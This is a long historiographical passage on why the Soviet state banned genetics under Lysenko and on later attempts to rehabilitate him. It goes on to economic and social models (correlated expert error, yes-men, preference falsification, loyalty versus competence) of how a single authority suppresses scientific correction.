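Few people lost their posts after 1965 for what they had done in 1948. Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, became president of the Agricultural Academy again in 1965 and held the post until 1978. Lysenko's followers kept control of departments, agricultural colleges and several universities, and went on training students. Lysenko kept his laboratory at Gorki Leninskie until he died in 1976.

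Purging the Lysenkoists would have repeated the methods of 1948, and some of them were competent breeders who had only used the required vocabulary. But because they kept their posts, geneticists in agricultural research often still worked under people who had helped to ban their subject.

The state also discouraged anyone from asking how it had happened. Geneticists could now publish on genes, but Borinskaya and colleagues describe a tacit ban on criticizing Lysenko that lasted until the mid-1980s. People who investigated the August session were prosecuted or driven out of the country. Zhores Medvedev, who published a history of the affair in the United States in 1969, spent part of 1970 in a Soviet psychiatric hospital and lost his citizenship in 1973. *Pravda* finally printed the Letter of Three Hundred, slightly shortened, on 13 January 1989.

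## How historians have explained the collapse, 1948 to 2026

By 2017 more than 1,000 publications on Lysenko and Lysenkoism had appeared, according to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, though nobody had yet written a full-length biography of him. Historians agree on most of the events but disagree about why a government that prided itself on being scientific banned a successful science. Several of their explanations reflect the politics of the decade in which they appeared.

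Any explanation of the ban on genetics also has to account for why physics and linguistics fared much better under Stalin, and why party officials let biologists attack Lysenko openly from 1945 to early 1948.

### Doctrine or dictatorship

In *Death of a science in Russia* (1949), Conway Zirkle, a botanist at the University of Pennsylvania and a committed anti-communist, collected reports of the August session and articles from *Pravda* for American readers. He held that Marxist doctrine required a theory like Lysenko's, because Marxists expect new conditions to produce new people, and genes that pass unchanged from parent to child seem to limit such change.

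Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Marxists whom no government was threatening. In the London Review of Books in 1986, the British biologist John Maynard Smith recalled that in 1950 his Marxism made him suspicious of genes, which were supposed to influence an organism's development while remaining unaffected themselves. He ran an experiment to show that fruit flies could pass on their adjustment to a new temperature, but it failed. His Marxist friends in biology were similarly hostile to genetics. Stalin had written in 1906 that neo-Lamarckism was replacing neo-Darwinism, as Young (1978) points out in *Getting Started on Lysenkoism*.

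But Marxists had no settled position on heredity for the party to enforce. Joravsky (1963) reviewed their writings in *Soviet Marxism and Biology*. Marx and Engels mostly left technical questions to biologists. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist after Engels, leaned towards Lamarck but said that only scientific research could settle the matter. Between 50 and 100 Soviet biologists joined Marxist discussion groups in the 1920s, and by the end of the decade most of them had moved from Lamarckism to genetics, with the approval of the official philosophers. In 1933 a Marxist institute published an anthology of Marx, Engels and Lenin on biology. Only one piece, an unfinished essay by Engels, seemed to bear on the inheritance of acquired characteristics, and the editors denied that he had taken any position on the question.

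If the Soviet state had used doctrine to decide which sciences to ban, physics should have been in at least as much danger as genetics. Lenin had written a book about the philosophy of physics and almost nothing about biology. According to The American Scholar, his version of materialism was unfortunate for relativity and quantum mechanics as well as for the gene.

Beauchamp (2001) still described the affair as an effort to fit science to Marxist dogma, but added "particularly as Comrade Stalin defined that dogma". This is a large concession, because if Stalin could define the dogma as he liked, it did not force him to ban anything.

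Other writers therefore explain the collapse mainly by Stalin's power and Lysenko's ambition. An early essay, *After the fall of Lyssenko*, placed him among scientists "driven by the will-to-power". Zhores Medvedev's history of 1969 and Valery Soyfer's *Lysenko and the Tragedy of Soviet Science* (1994) are the best-known versions of this account. Both men had studied biology in the Soviet Union while Lysenko was powerful.

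Soyfer's later article *Stalin and the Fighters Against the Cell Theory* gives an example of Stalin overruling scientists. Most of them rejected Olga Lepeshinskaia's claim that cells form from unstructured living matter. Stalin ordered two academies to hold a special meeting, at which 27 biologists supported her. In 1950 she was the sole recipient of a Stalin Prize awarded outside the normal procedure and at the wrong time of year. Borinskaya and colleagues take a similar view of the August 1948 session. They call Lysenko "only Stalin's minion" and think that without Stalin the session would have been a scandal confined to the Agricultural Academy.

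This explanation fits the archival evidence well, since Stalin edited Lysenko's report himself. But Stalin also freed linguistics from Marr's school and let physicists keep relativity, so his power alone cannot explain why genetics did worse. The explanation also accounts poorly for the years around 1930, when Lysenko's support came from Ukrainian officials and respected scientists.

### Practice and peasants

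Joravsky thought Lysenko benefited from a change in Marxist philosophy. From 1930 its supreme law was that "practice" came before theory, and because Stalin was in charge of practice, only he could develop the philosophy further. At a meeting in March 1931, speakers condemned both Lamarckism and genetics and called for a new Marxist biology, but none could describe it. Biologists also had to produce results for the collective farms. Joravsky compared them to scientists under a bishop who defines a heretic as anyone with an opinion, then orders them to express opinions and use those opinions to make fertilizer.

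Joravsky told the whole story at length in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970). Roll-Hansen sums up the book's theme as "bossism", the rule of officials who stifled real science and allowed pseudoscience to thrive.

Joravsky's explanation that officials judged theories by their practical results works only if we add that they relied on reported results, and that Lysenko and his supporters produced many of the reports. Lysenko's methods failed in practice, and if officials had judged him by actual results, the trials of vernalization would have discredited him by 1935.

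In the 1970s Western Marxists looked for the causes in Soviet society. Lecourt, in *Proletarian Science?* (1976), asked whether Lysenko's ideas corresponded to wider social forces in the Soviet Union. In an essay the same year, the American biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins accepted that Lysenko had set Soviet genetics back a generation, but thought that Stalin's patronage was only part of the reason. Another reason, they argued, was that the government distrusted its experts, because most senior scientists in 1930 came from the pre-revolutionary middle classes and many had opposed the Bolsheviks.

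Young, who admired the essay, adds evidence about grain. In May 1928 Stalin complained that the harvest had returned to its pre-war level but that only half as much grain was reaching the market. Small peasant farms grew over 80% of the grain and traditionally ate at least 85% of what they grew, so they sold only about 12% of the national harvest. Stalin wanted to export grain to pay for heavy industry. Young also describes a dispute among economic planners, in which "geneticists" held that the existing economy limited what a plan could achieve and "teleologists" thought willpower could overcome those limits. Stalin sided with the teleologists. The parallel with biology is suggestive, but the shared word "geneticists" is not enough to show that one dispute influenced the other.

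These conditions explain why the government wanted a miracle in farming, but not why it went on believing in one that failed. Collectivization, which made the crisis so much worse, was also the government's own policy. Lecourt also traced the idea of a separate "proletarian science" to the early Bolshevik thinker Aleksandr Bogdanov, but Stalin mocked the notion of class science in the margin of Lysenko's 1948 report.

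Lewontin and Levins argued that Lysenko's supporters had misused Marxism. In their view, Marxism warns scientists against narrow thinking but cannot settle particular questions about nature. Maynard Smith replied that people can always say afterwards that a philosophy, correctly applied, would have given the right answer. Most Marxists had been on the wrong side while the question was still open.

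### After the archives opened

Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* (1997) presents the geneticists and Lysenko's followers as rival groups seeking support from the same officials. Spinuzzi notes in a summary of the book that members of each discipline had to compete for the state's resources as it centralized science, and that politics made the competition much rougher.

DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov give several examples of how both sides adapted to events. Lysenko's side had called genetics fascist, and the geneticists had pointed to their anti-fascist colleagues in Britain and the United States. After the Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939, Lysenko dropped the word "fascist" at the October conference, and the geneticists said less about those colleagues. Lysenko's opponents had themselves called for the public debates of 1936 and 1939, and after the first one the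 Agricultural Academy gave genetics considerable new funds.

In 1945 the geneticist Anton Zhebrak asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko. They responded with Dobzhansky's translation of Lysenko's book, a book-length critique by British plant scientists, and more than a dozen articles and reviews. The word "Lysenkoism" dates from this campaign. Soviet officials took the criticism seriously until the summer of 1947, when the Cold War turned foreign support into a liability.

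This is by far the best account of why the geneticists' fortunes rose and fell after the war. But competition for money cannot fully explain why genetics was banned, because scientists compete for money in every country and the losers' subject rarely becomes illegal. The Cold War cannot be the whole explanation either, because physicists with close ties to the West survived the campaign of 1949.

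Roll-Hansen asks why so many scientists had helped Lysenko. He identifies two preconditions from the early 1930s: Lysenko had wide support among scientists, and people who debated science policy had come to accept a view of science that made strong political intervention legitimate. In *Wishful Science*, Roll-Hansen (2008) traces that view to two principles of Soviet policy: the unity of theory and practice, and the practice criterion of truth. Joravsky blamed political bosses for putting practice above theory, and Roll-Hansen adds that many scientists agreed with them.

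Vavilov is the most important case. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of Roll-Hansen's book *The Lysenko Effect* (2005), points out that Lysenko's first experiments were in line with the plant physiology of the time. Roll-Hansen (2013) writes that Vavilov praised this physiology but was critical of Lysenko's genetics from the start. He hesitated to say so in public because he hoped that proper experiments would eventually convince even the politicians, a hope that ended with the terror of 1936 and 1937.

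Roll-Hansen also says that by 1948 crude pragmatism had seriously eroded scientists' independent judgment on political questions. This is hard to reconcile with the letters biologists wrote and the conferences they held against Lysenko in the previous three years. Those biologists showed sound judgment, but Stalin had the authority to decide.

Pollock studies Stalin's last years, which he says most earlier historians passed over, and argues that Soviet ideology then gave growing weight to scientific truth. In his account, Stalin wanted correct science and backed Lysenko because he thought Lysenko was correct. Khrushchev later tried to put party loyalty first again, which prolonged Lysenko's power in agriculture while almost every other field moved the other way.

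Pollock's account explains the linguistics articles and the attacks on Lysenko in the *Botanical Journal*. But genetics was still illegal when Stalin died. Wanting the truth did not help him recognize it, and few biologists could safely tell him he had been wrong in 1948.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares what each explanation predicts with what happened. The last column gives the role each explanation implies for the single authority. A single authority could be a condition of the collapse without being its cause, just as a fire needs oxygen but is lit by something else.

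| Explanation | Physics and linguistics | Criticism of Lysenko, 1945 to early 1948 | Single authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marxist doctrine | Physics should have suffered as much as genetics, and did not | There should have been little, since the doctrine was the same | Condition |
| Dictator and careerist | A field without a Lysenko should escape, as physics did | It should have stopped when Stalin took sides in October 1947, but went on for months | Cause |
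| Officials who put practice first | Physics should escape and linguistics should attract no interest; only the first holds | There should have been little while farms needed quick results | Cause |
| Farm crisis and class conflict | Neither field fed anyone, so both should escape; linguistics suffered under Marr for 20 years | There should have been little, since the crisis continued | Condition |
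| Rival groups | The group with better patrons should win, which fits both | It should have lasted as long as the wartime alliance, and roughly did | Condition |
| Scientists who accepted the test of practice | Physics should escape; linguistics is unclear | Biologists should have been too compromised to criticize, and were not | Condition |
| Stalin's wish for correct science | Both should end with sound theories, and did, though physiology got a new orthodoxy | Stalin should have allowed debate, and did | Cause |

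Krementsov's and Pollock's explanations fit the events best, partly because they are flexible. Historians often find it hard to tell which group had the better patrons without looking at who won, and they can read almost any decision by Stalin as a sincere attempt to find the truth. The two explanations are also compatible, since rival groups could appeal to Stalin while he wanted the right answer, and he could still choose the wrong group, as he did in biology.

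Soviet physics answered to the same authority and relativity survived, so having a single authority cannot explain why genetics did worse. Lysenko's promises, Stalin's own beliefs and the Cold War explain that better. But there could have been no ban without a single authority. Mistakes like Lysenko's can start anywhere. Maynard Smith and his Marxist friends in Britain distrusted genes, and Japanese biologists debated Lysenko's ideas for years, but none of them could stop anyone else from doing genetics. The Soviet state could, and it made Lysenko's mistake binding on the whole country for 16 years.

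### Epigenetics and the defence of Lysenko

Since about 2000, several Russian writers have tried to restore Lysenko's reputation, some by presenting him as a pioneer of epigenetics, the study of changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence. For example, a cell can attach small chemical tags to its DNA that help switch a gene off, and organisms sometimes pass such tags on to their offspring.

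The most substantial defence of Lysenko is a 2014 book by Zhivotovsky, a biostatistician at the Institute of General Genetics, the successor to Lysenko's institute. His strongest evidence is an American volume on vernalization from 1948, which opens with the cover of a book by Lysenko and includes his portrait among those of eight leading contributors to the subject. Zhivotovsky argues that after Stalin's death criticizing Lysenko became a way of criticizing the old regime, so writers left out his discoveries and invented stories about him. He also asks how an ignorant man could have led a major country's agricultural science for more than 25 years.

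Zhivotovsky is right that Lysenko had an international reputation in plant physiology, and popular accounts exaggerate Lysenko's part in the Soviet famines. But the portrait honoured his work on how cold affects flowering, which has no bearing on whether genes exist. The party leadership's control of the appointment explains Lysenko's career.

Other defenders go further. In a 2014 book, the vegetable grower Petr Kononkov, a former student of Lysenko's, wrote that Lysenko had saved the country from famine and called geneticists national traitors. The Ministry of Culture helped pay for the book. The entomologist Anatolii Shatalkin condemns the August session as a pogrom, but blames Central Committee ideologists, Anglo-American scientists and the US State Department for setting the two sides against each other.

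Vernalization shows why epigenetics does not vindicate Lysenko. The effect of cold on wheat's genes is epigenetic, but it disappears in the next generation, so Lysenko's claim that chilling turns a winter variety into a spring one is wrong. Many epigenetic tags are also attached to DNA and regulate genes, so citing them in Lysenko's favour means accepting that genes exist, which he denied.

The American historian Loren Graham replied to the revival in *Lysenko's Ghost* (2016). He accepted that organisms sometimes inherit acquired characteristics but gave Lysenko no credit, because the belief was far older than Lysenko and his experiments were too poor to support it. Borinskaya and colleagues accuse Zhivotovsky of ignoring facts and distorting quotations. For instance, Zhivotovsky writes that geneticists in the 1920s thought genes fixed every trait and the environment merely fed the organism,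 although Muller had shown by 1927 that X-rays change genes. Another Russian geneticist, S. G. Inge-Vechtomov, titled his review of Zhivotovsky's book "The book, after which I want to wash my hands".

Critics disagree about how much the revival matters. *The Science of Power*, a Washington Free Beacon review of Graham's book, says it is less significant than Graham admits. Borinskaya and colleagues say that most Russian scientists regard Lysenko's biology as long dead, but they connect its defenders with nostalgia for Stalin, to whom Russians have put up more than 100 new statues since 2000. They add that the defenders all learned from Lysenkoist textbooks and began their careers under students of Lysenko's followers. This training may explain the defenders' sympathies, but it isn't evidence against their biology.

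Some writers outside Russia use epigenetics to criticize both sides. Kumar (2022), in *Engels, Reductionism and Epigenetics*, argues from a Marxist position that classical genetics and Lysenkoism were opposite forms of reductionism. Briongos Garcés, in *Ghosts of science* (2026), calls the affair an "anti-exemplar", a famous failure that discourages scientists from returning to the ideas involved, and says epigenetics is reopening research that the affair had blocked. This is plausible, since few biologists would want their work compared with Lysenko's. But the claim needs evidence of projects that scientists dropped or funders refused for this reason, and Maynard Smith, a British biologist, was able to test Lamarckism in flies at the height of the controversy.

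### Lysenko's name as an accusation

Soon after the August session, the Americans Muller, Dobzhansky and Dunn likened Lysenkoism to American creationists' rejection of evolution. Roll-Hansen reports that the comparison was unpopular and brought accusations of arrogance and elitism. "Lysenkoism" later became a synonym for pseudoscience, and deJong-Lambert warns in *The Uses of the Dead in the Science of Life* that people can take such a label for granted, just as they can an accepted theory.

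In the United States in 2025, both sides of one dispute made the charge of Lysenkoism. In August the virologist Angela Rasmussen published an essay about Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. *Bhattacharya is the New Lysenko* (Rasmussen 2025) accuses him of rising through political favour and promoting unsupported ideas that serve those in power. She says she began the essay after noticing that he had repeatedly accused his opponents of Lysenkoism. He and those opponents had clashed over the Great Barrington Declaration of 2020, which he co-wrote and which proposed letting Covid-19 spread among people at low risk while protecting the vulnerable. The German magazine Spektrum lists Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, and "cancel culture" among the keywords for its column on the "Lysenko effect".

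Rasmussen's history is wrong in places. She calls Lysenko president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but he headed the Agricultural Academy. She also blames the Soviet famine of the 1930s partly on sowing seeds too close together, a practice associated with the later famine in China.

A fair comparison with Lysenkoism needs at least four features:

1. Tests have contradicted the doctrine's factual claims. An unwise policy or a budget cut is a different kind of failure.
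2. One authority controls nearly all the posts, funds and journals in the field, so a critic who loses one job cannot easily find another.
3. The authority makes the doctrine binding and punishes scientists who reject it.
4. The doctrine's supporters control the tests of their own claims.

Mass death is not on the list because Lysenko's responsibility for famine is doubtful in the Soviet cases and only partial in China, and because the ban on genetics would have been a disaster for science even without a famine.

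Neither accusation of 2025 fully meets the second condition. The NIH has enormous influence over American biology, and its director could do great harm to a field by withholding grants. But biologists can also work for companies, private foundations or foreign universities, and Rasmussen could attack the director under her own name. Bhattacharya remained a professor at Stanford throughout the pandemic and then became head of the NIH, whereas Rapoport could not return to science for about ten years. The comparison cannot settle whether Rasmussen or Bhattacharya was right about Covid-19. A more specific charge, such as that an agency had rejected grant applications because of the applicants' opinions, would be easier to check.

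## Theories of why one authority stops correction, from Polanyi to formal models

British scientists began arguing in the 1930s about whether a government should direct research, and both sides used the Soviet Union as their main example. The physicist John Desmond Bernal wanted science planned for the benefit of society, while the chemist Michael Polanyi thought planning would destroy it. Economists later worked out more exactly how people who answer to one authority can all report the same wrong conclusion.

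### Bernal, Polanyi and the planning of science

Bernal (1938) argued in his essay *The Social Function of Science* that science gives people the means to satisfy their material needs. He expanded the essay into a book of the same title, published in January 1939. According to a 1939 review, the book contrasted the haphazard science of western Europe with the planned and properly funded research of Soviet Russia.

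Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and discussed planning with the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin, three years before Stalin had Bukharin shot. As Beddelem recounts, Bukharin saw no contradiction between a comprehensive plan for science and limited academic freedom. He thought the plan would only confirm what scientists in a socialist society already wanted to study. He did not explain what would happen to a scientist who wanted to study something else.

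Polanyi set out his case most fully more than 20 years later, in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He starts from the way scientists depend on one another. People shelling peas would shell just as many in separate rooms, but scientists cut off from each other would soon run out of good problems, because each builds on what the others have published. Science therefore already has a kind of coordination, although nobody is in charge.

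He then imagines a group of helpers who have to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. Dividing the pieces among them fails, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. Giving each helper a full set works little better than leaving the puzzle to the best of them. The fastest way is for everyone to work on one puzzle in full view of the others, so that each time a piece is added, somebody can see where the next one goes. Since nobody has seen the finished picture, nobody can plan the steps in advance. A director who insisted on choosing every piece would slow the group to the speed of one person.

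Somebody still has to decide which results are sound, and no scientist understands more than a tiny part of science. But most can judge work in neighboring fields. A plant breeder can follow a fly geneticist's crosses, and a mathematician can check the geneticist's ratios, as Kolmogorov did in 1940. These overlaps link all fields, and Polanyi concludes that scientific authority is "established between scientists, not above them".

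Polanyi's evidence that central direction cannot work is weaker than his argument. In 1945 a British government committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects that universities should develop. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities seven recommendations, which had almost no effect. Polanyi treats this as proof that no central authority can improve on what scientists do spontaneously. But the Society could neither pay universities to follow its advice nor punish them for ignoring it, so the episode is weak evidence about a government that could do both.

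He also recalls a radio programme in January 1945 when neither he nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. A few months later, the atomic bomb was one. This supports his claim that nobody can foresee the practical benefits of basic research 40 years ahead. But the people building the bomb already knew of this use that January, and they were working on a government project with a fixed goal.

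Bernal's answer to Polanyi was that unplanned science also serves its patrons. Companies pay for research that promises a profit, and governments pay for weapons research, so a scientist who feels free may only be choosing among the problems that somebody will fund. In *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, the philosopher Hartl (2012) also takes the danger of economic influence seriously, and notes that Polanyi himself warned of it. Hartl favors a more moderate version of Polanyi's main conclusions.

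Polanyi and Bernal could each claim that events had proved him right. Polanyi wrote in 1962 that the movement for planned science had petered out. But a writer in The New York Review of Books observed that by the mid-1950s most industrialized countries were adopting the administrative techniques that Bernal had foreseen. Much of their disagreement arose because they had different kinds of research in mind. The philosopher Márta Fehér explains that Polanyi separated pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which seeks useful knowledge. He expressly set aside the large amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories.

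This distinction does not fit Lysenko's career very well. Vernalization was applied research with a clear practical aim, which a government can reasonably commission. The harm came from how officials treated the answer. A government that asks whether chilled seed raises yields has only chosen the question, and its scientists can still say that it doesn't. By the late 1930s, Soviet scientists could no longer safely say so.

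Polanyi wrote that it makes no difference whether grants come from one source or many, so long as each grant follows scientific opinion. Soviet genetics in the 1920s supports this view, since the state paid for nearly all of it and it was excellent. But he said little about what keeps a sole funder following scientific opinion once that opinion becomes unwelcome. He relied mainly on public respect for science, which did not protect Vavilov.

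### When a thousand judges count as two

When one authority trains, employs and rewards all the experts, they may sincerely make the same mistake, or they may share a reason to misreport their findings. Adding more experts helps little in either case, but the two problems need different remedies.

To see how shared mistakes work, suppose a government asks *n* judges how much a treatment raises the yield of wheat and averages their answers. Each judge's error has variance σ², where σ is its typical size. If the errors are independent, the average has variance σ²/*n*. So if a thousand judges are each typically wrong by 20 kg per hectare, their average is typically wrong by 20/√1,000, or about 0.6 kg per hectare.

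Now suppose that the judges all learned from the same textbook. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the total error is *n*σ² for the judges taken singly, plus *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ² for the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

A panel of *m* fully independent judges would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

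*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a thousand judges is about as accurate as the average of two independent judges, and is typically wrong by 20/√2, or 14 kg. The effective number of judges never exceeds 1/*r*, however many the government consults. Averaging cancels out the part of each judge's error that is the judge's own, but not the part that all the judges share.

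A single outsider can therefore improve a collective judgment more than hundreds of additional insiders. If one equally good judge whose errors are unrelated to theirs joins the thousand judges who count as two, and the government gives the newcomer a third of the weight, the effective number rises from two to three. Going from 10 insiders to 1,000 raised it by less than 0.2. This is a good reason to value contact with foreign science even in a country with many scientists of its own.

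Soviet textbooks created this kind of shared error. A hundred graduates taught from Feiginson's Michurinist textbook could have sincerely told an official that the chromosome theory was wrong, and the official would have learned little more than from reading the book.

The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation, which is never quite true. Agreement on one question is not enough to work out *r*, because judges also agree when they are all correct. Estimating *r* takes many questions with known answers, which is how researchers have measured it for AI models.

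### Yes-men

An adviser who knows the right answer can also gain by giving a different one. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast 1993) showed how this can happen in an ordinary firm whose boss is trying to reward good work. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss needs to know some number, such as the best setting for part of a design. A worker can estimate the number, and more effort makes the estimate more accurate. The boss also has a rough estimate.

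If the true number will eventually come out, the boss can pay the worker for having been close to it. Otherwise, the boss can only compare the worker's report with the boss's own estimate, and so pays more for reports that come near it. This makes some sense because the boss's estimate contains some truth, so a careful worker will usually come closer to it than a careless one.

The scheme breaks down when the worker can find out what the boss thinks. The worker then gains by studying the boss as well as the problem, and the report shifts from the evidence towards the boss's opinion. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, so that workers have no reason to slant their reports. Workers' desire to conform is also likely to make firms centralize more decisions.

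A simple example, which is not Prendergast's own model, shows why asking more people does not help. A researcher runs a fair trial of a new farming method and finds a gain of 0 kg per hectare. The ruler has made it known that he expects 20. The researcher gives the ruler's view 80% of the weight and the trial 20%, and reports 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16. If 1,000 researchers do the same, the average of their reports is still 16.

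Trial results would vary by chance, perhaps with a standard deviation of 10 kg. Because each trial counts for only a fifth of the report, the reports would have a standard deviation of only 2 kg, and the average of 1,000 would be 16 kg with a standard error of 0.06 kg. The ruler would see experts agreeing far more closely than their own measurements did, and might take this as a sign of quality. The ruler could not detect the problem from the effective number of judges, because the researchers' errors in the field could be completely independent.

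A ruler who knew that his opinion had 80% of the weight in the report could undo the bias. He would subtract his contribution and divide by the weight left for the evidence, which gives (16 − 0.8 × 20) ÷ 0.2 = 0. But if he wrongly believed that his opinion had counted for only half, he would calculate (16 − 0.5 × 20) ÷ 0.5 = 12 and might order every farm to adopt a useless method. If the researchers were frightened enough to give his view all the weight, every report would be 20 whatever the trials had found, and no calculation could recover the results.

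He could measure the weight by an experiment of his own. If he let one group of researchers believe that he expected 20 and another that he expected 0, they would report 16 and 0. A difference of 20 in his apparent opinion would have moved the reports by 16, so the weight would be 80%. He would have to conceal his real opinion and prevent the two groups from comparing notes. Overcoming Bias similarly recommends that bosses in firms hide their estimates for as long as possible. It adds that real bosses with yes-men usually do the opposite, perhaps to show dominance, or because their own superiors would think less of a boss whose staff disagreed with him.

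The August session of 1948 comes close to showing what happens when a ruler's opinion becomes known. Three of the eight speakers who had defended genetics recanted at the sitting where Lysenko announced the Central Committee's approval, though nobody had produced new evidence about heredity. The three were trying to save their careers, which is a much stronger motive than a bonus, but under either motive people adjust what they say to match their superior's view.

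In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins found that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. Stalin's dealings with biology met both conditions, whereas a test explosion would soon have exposed a physicist who had told him what he wanted to hear.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute Prendergast's conclusion that an employer has to choose between effort and honesty. They show that what they call an integrity contract can secure both. If they are right, a single employer does not inevitably get biased reports. But such a contract only helps if the worker trusts the employer to honour it after hearing bad news, and Soviet scientists had no way to enforce a contract against Stalin.

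### Hidden opinions

After a scientist recants in public, neither the ruler nor the scientist's colleagues can be sure what the scientist thinks. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) modeled this to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including some of their leaders. Each person in the model has a private preference *x*, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition, but has to pick one side in public.

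Two things influence the choice. A side offers its supporters rewards, such as company and protection, which grow with its share of public support. People also dislike betraying their own beliefs, and the further their public position is from their private one, the more it costs them. They ignore their effect on the outcome, because one voice among so many hardly matters. A person therefore sides with the opposition when

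F(*S*) + N(*x*) > f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*)

Here *S* is the share of support people expect the opposition to have, *F* and *f* are the rewards of joining the opposition and the government, respectively, and *N* is the value of being true to oneself.

Suppose that each side's reward is 10 times its share of support and that N(*x*) is 6*x*. Someone who completely opposes the government (*x* = 1) speaks out only if 10*S* + 6 is greater than 10(1 − *S*), so *S* must exceed 20%. A milder opponent with *x* = 0.75 speaks out only if *S* exceeds 35%. If every biologist in an institute has *x* = 1 but expects only 10% of the others to speak out, they all stay silent, which seems to confirm their expectation. If something raises the expected share to 25%, they all speak out at once, although nobody's opinion has changed.

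The academician who refused to sign a paper against Lysenko, then signed it a few days later only once it carried two famous names, behaved much like this. His knowledge of genetics had presumably not changed in between. Kuran also accounts for famous names by giving influential people more weight in the total.

People who hide an opinion usually hide the evidence for it too. A professor who recanted in 1948 could not go on teaching the 3:1 ratio, since anyone who taught it would seem to believe it. Many of the professor's students would then never see the evidence. They would sincerely believe what their professor had only pretended to believe, so lifting the pressure would no longer correct the error. This may be part of why Soviet genetics took so long to recover after people could criticize Lysenko again.

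Some people also hide unwelcome facts from themselves. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models people who feel pleasure or distress when they think about their future and who choose how to interpret and remember bad news. When other people's denial makes everyone's prospects worse, the truth becomes more painful to face, so denial can spread. An official who had staked his career on Lysenko's wheat had reason to ignore poor yields, and the more of his superiors ignored them, the worse the news he would have had to face.

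Hidden opinions are a problem for historians as well. Kojevnikov, in *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture*, notes that the postwar Soviet Union left records of only a few episodes of politicians and scientists arguing about the limits of each other's authority, and that most of these involved physicists. Kuran adds that once a hidden conflict comes into the open, people easily find reasons why it had to end as it did. That is a reason to doubt confident claims that Lysenko was bound to win in 1948 or that his fall was inevitable.

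Kuran's assumption that one voice hardly matters fits a nation better than a profession. Soviet genetics had only a few dozen leading figures, and some of them could reasonably think their own conduct would affect the result. This may help explain why Rapoport spoke out when the model predicts silence.

### Loyalty against competence

A ruler could avoid many of these problems by appointing people who can recognize the truth and will report it, but he may not want to. In "Dictators and Their Viziers", the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin describe a ruler who fears that his chief adviser will betray him to a rival. Capable advisers are more dangerous to him because they are better at judging which rivals are strong enough to win.

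An example with invented payoffs shows the logic. Half of all plots would succeed. An adviser gains 10 by joining a successful plot, loses 15 by joining a failed one, and gets 0 by staying loyal. An incompetent adviser cannot tell the plots apart and expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5 from joining, so he stays loyal. A competent adviser joins only the plots that will succeed and gains 10 each time. A ruler who values his own survival may therefore choose the incompetent adviser and accept worse advice on everything else.

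In a later model, Egorov and Sonin add repression. Repression makes a ruler less likely to fall, but it also gives him more to lose if he does. He then cares even more about loyalty and less about competence, so he chooses advisers who are less able to stop a disastrous decision. They give Mao's Great Leap Forward as an example of a huge miscalculation that better-informed subordinates had no chance of preventing.

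The party's Secretariat made a similar choice in Soviet biology after the August session, when it replaced the statistician Nemchinov with Stoletov at the Timiryazev Academy. Nemchinov was well qualified to tell the government whether its farm trials meant anything, but the leadership gave up his expertise to get agreement.

The match is loose, because Nemchinov was not plotting against anyone. A scientist instead threatens a ruler because he can show that a policy the ruler has personally backed does not work. Stalin also did not always prefer loyalty. He put up with able and sometimes difficult physicists on the bomb project, presumably because loyal but mediocre ones could not have built a bomb. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), Sonin calls the original theory a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts.

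### Rival teams and many funders

One authority can fund competing teams, as the Soviet government did in the bomb project. This is a serious objection to the idea that a single funder always prevents correction. Teams with different training and methods will make less closely related mistakes, so rivalry raises the effective number of judges. But rivalry alone doesn't stop yes-men, because two teams that both want to please the ruler will both report 16. Competition might even push them closer to 20. Rivalry produces honest reports only if the ruler rewards each team for finding real flaws in the other's work, or settles the matter by an outcome that nobody can dispute.

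The rivalry also lasts only as long as the authority wants it to. After the war, biologists had what looked like official permission to criticize Lysenko, but Stalin withdrew it within a few days in August 1948.

Many funders can still share one error. Polanyi acknowledges that scientific opinion suppresses unlikely ideas, and he thinks it should. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up enormous amounts of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the work, but none of them believed it or thought it worth repeating. They seem to have missed nothing by ignoring it. Polanyi also remarks that in 1962 any proposal to retest the inheritance of acquired characteristics would be severely discouraged from the start. Western geneticists had far better grounds for their opinion than Lysenko had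 for his, but most of their funders would have turned down such a proposal for the same reasons.

The number of funders therefore matters less than how independently they decide. Suppose a good but unorthodox project has a 10% chance of approval from any one funder. If 20 funders decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If all 20 follow the same advisers, the chance is still 10%.

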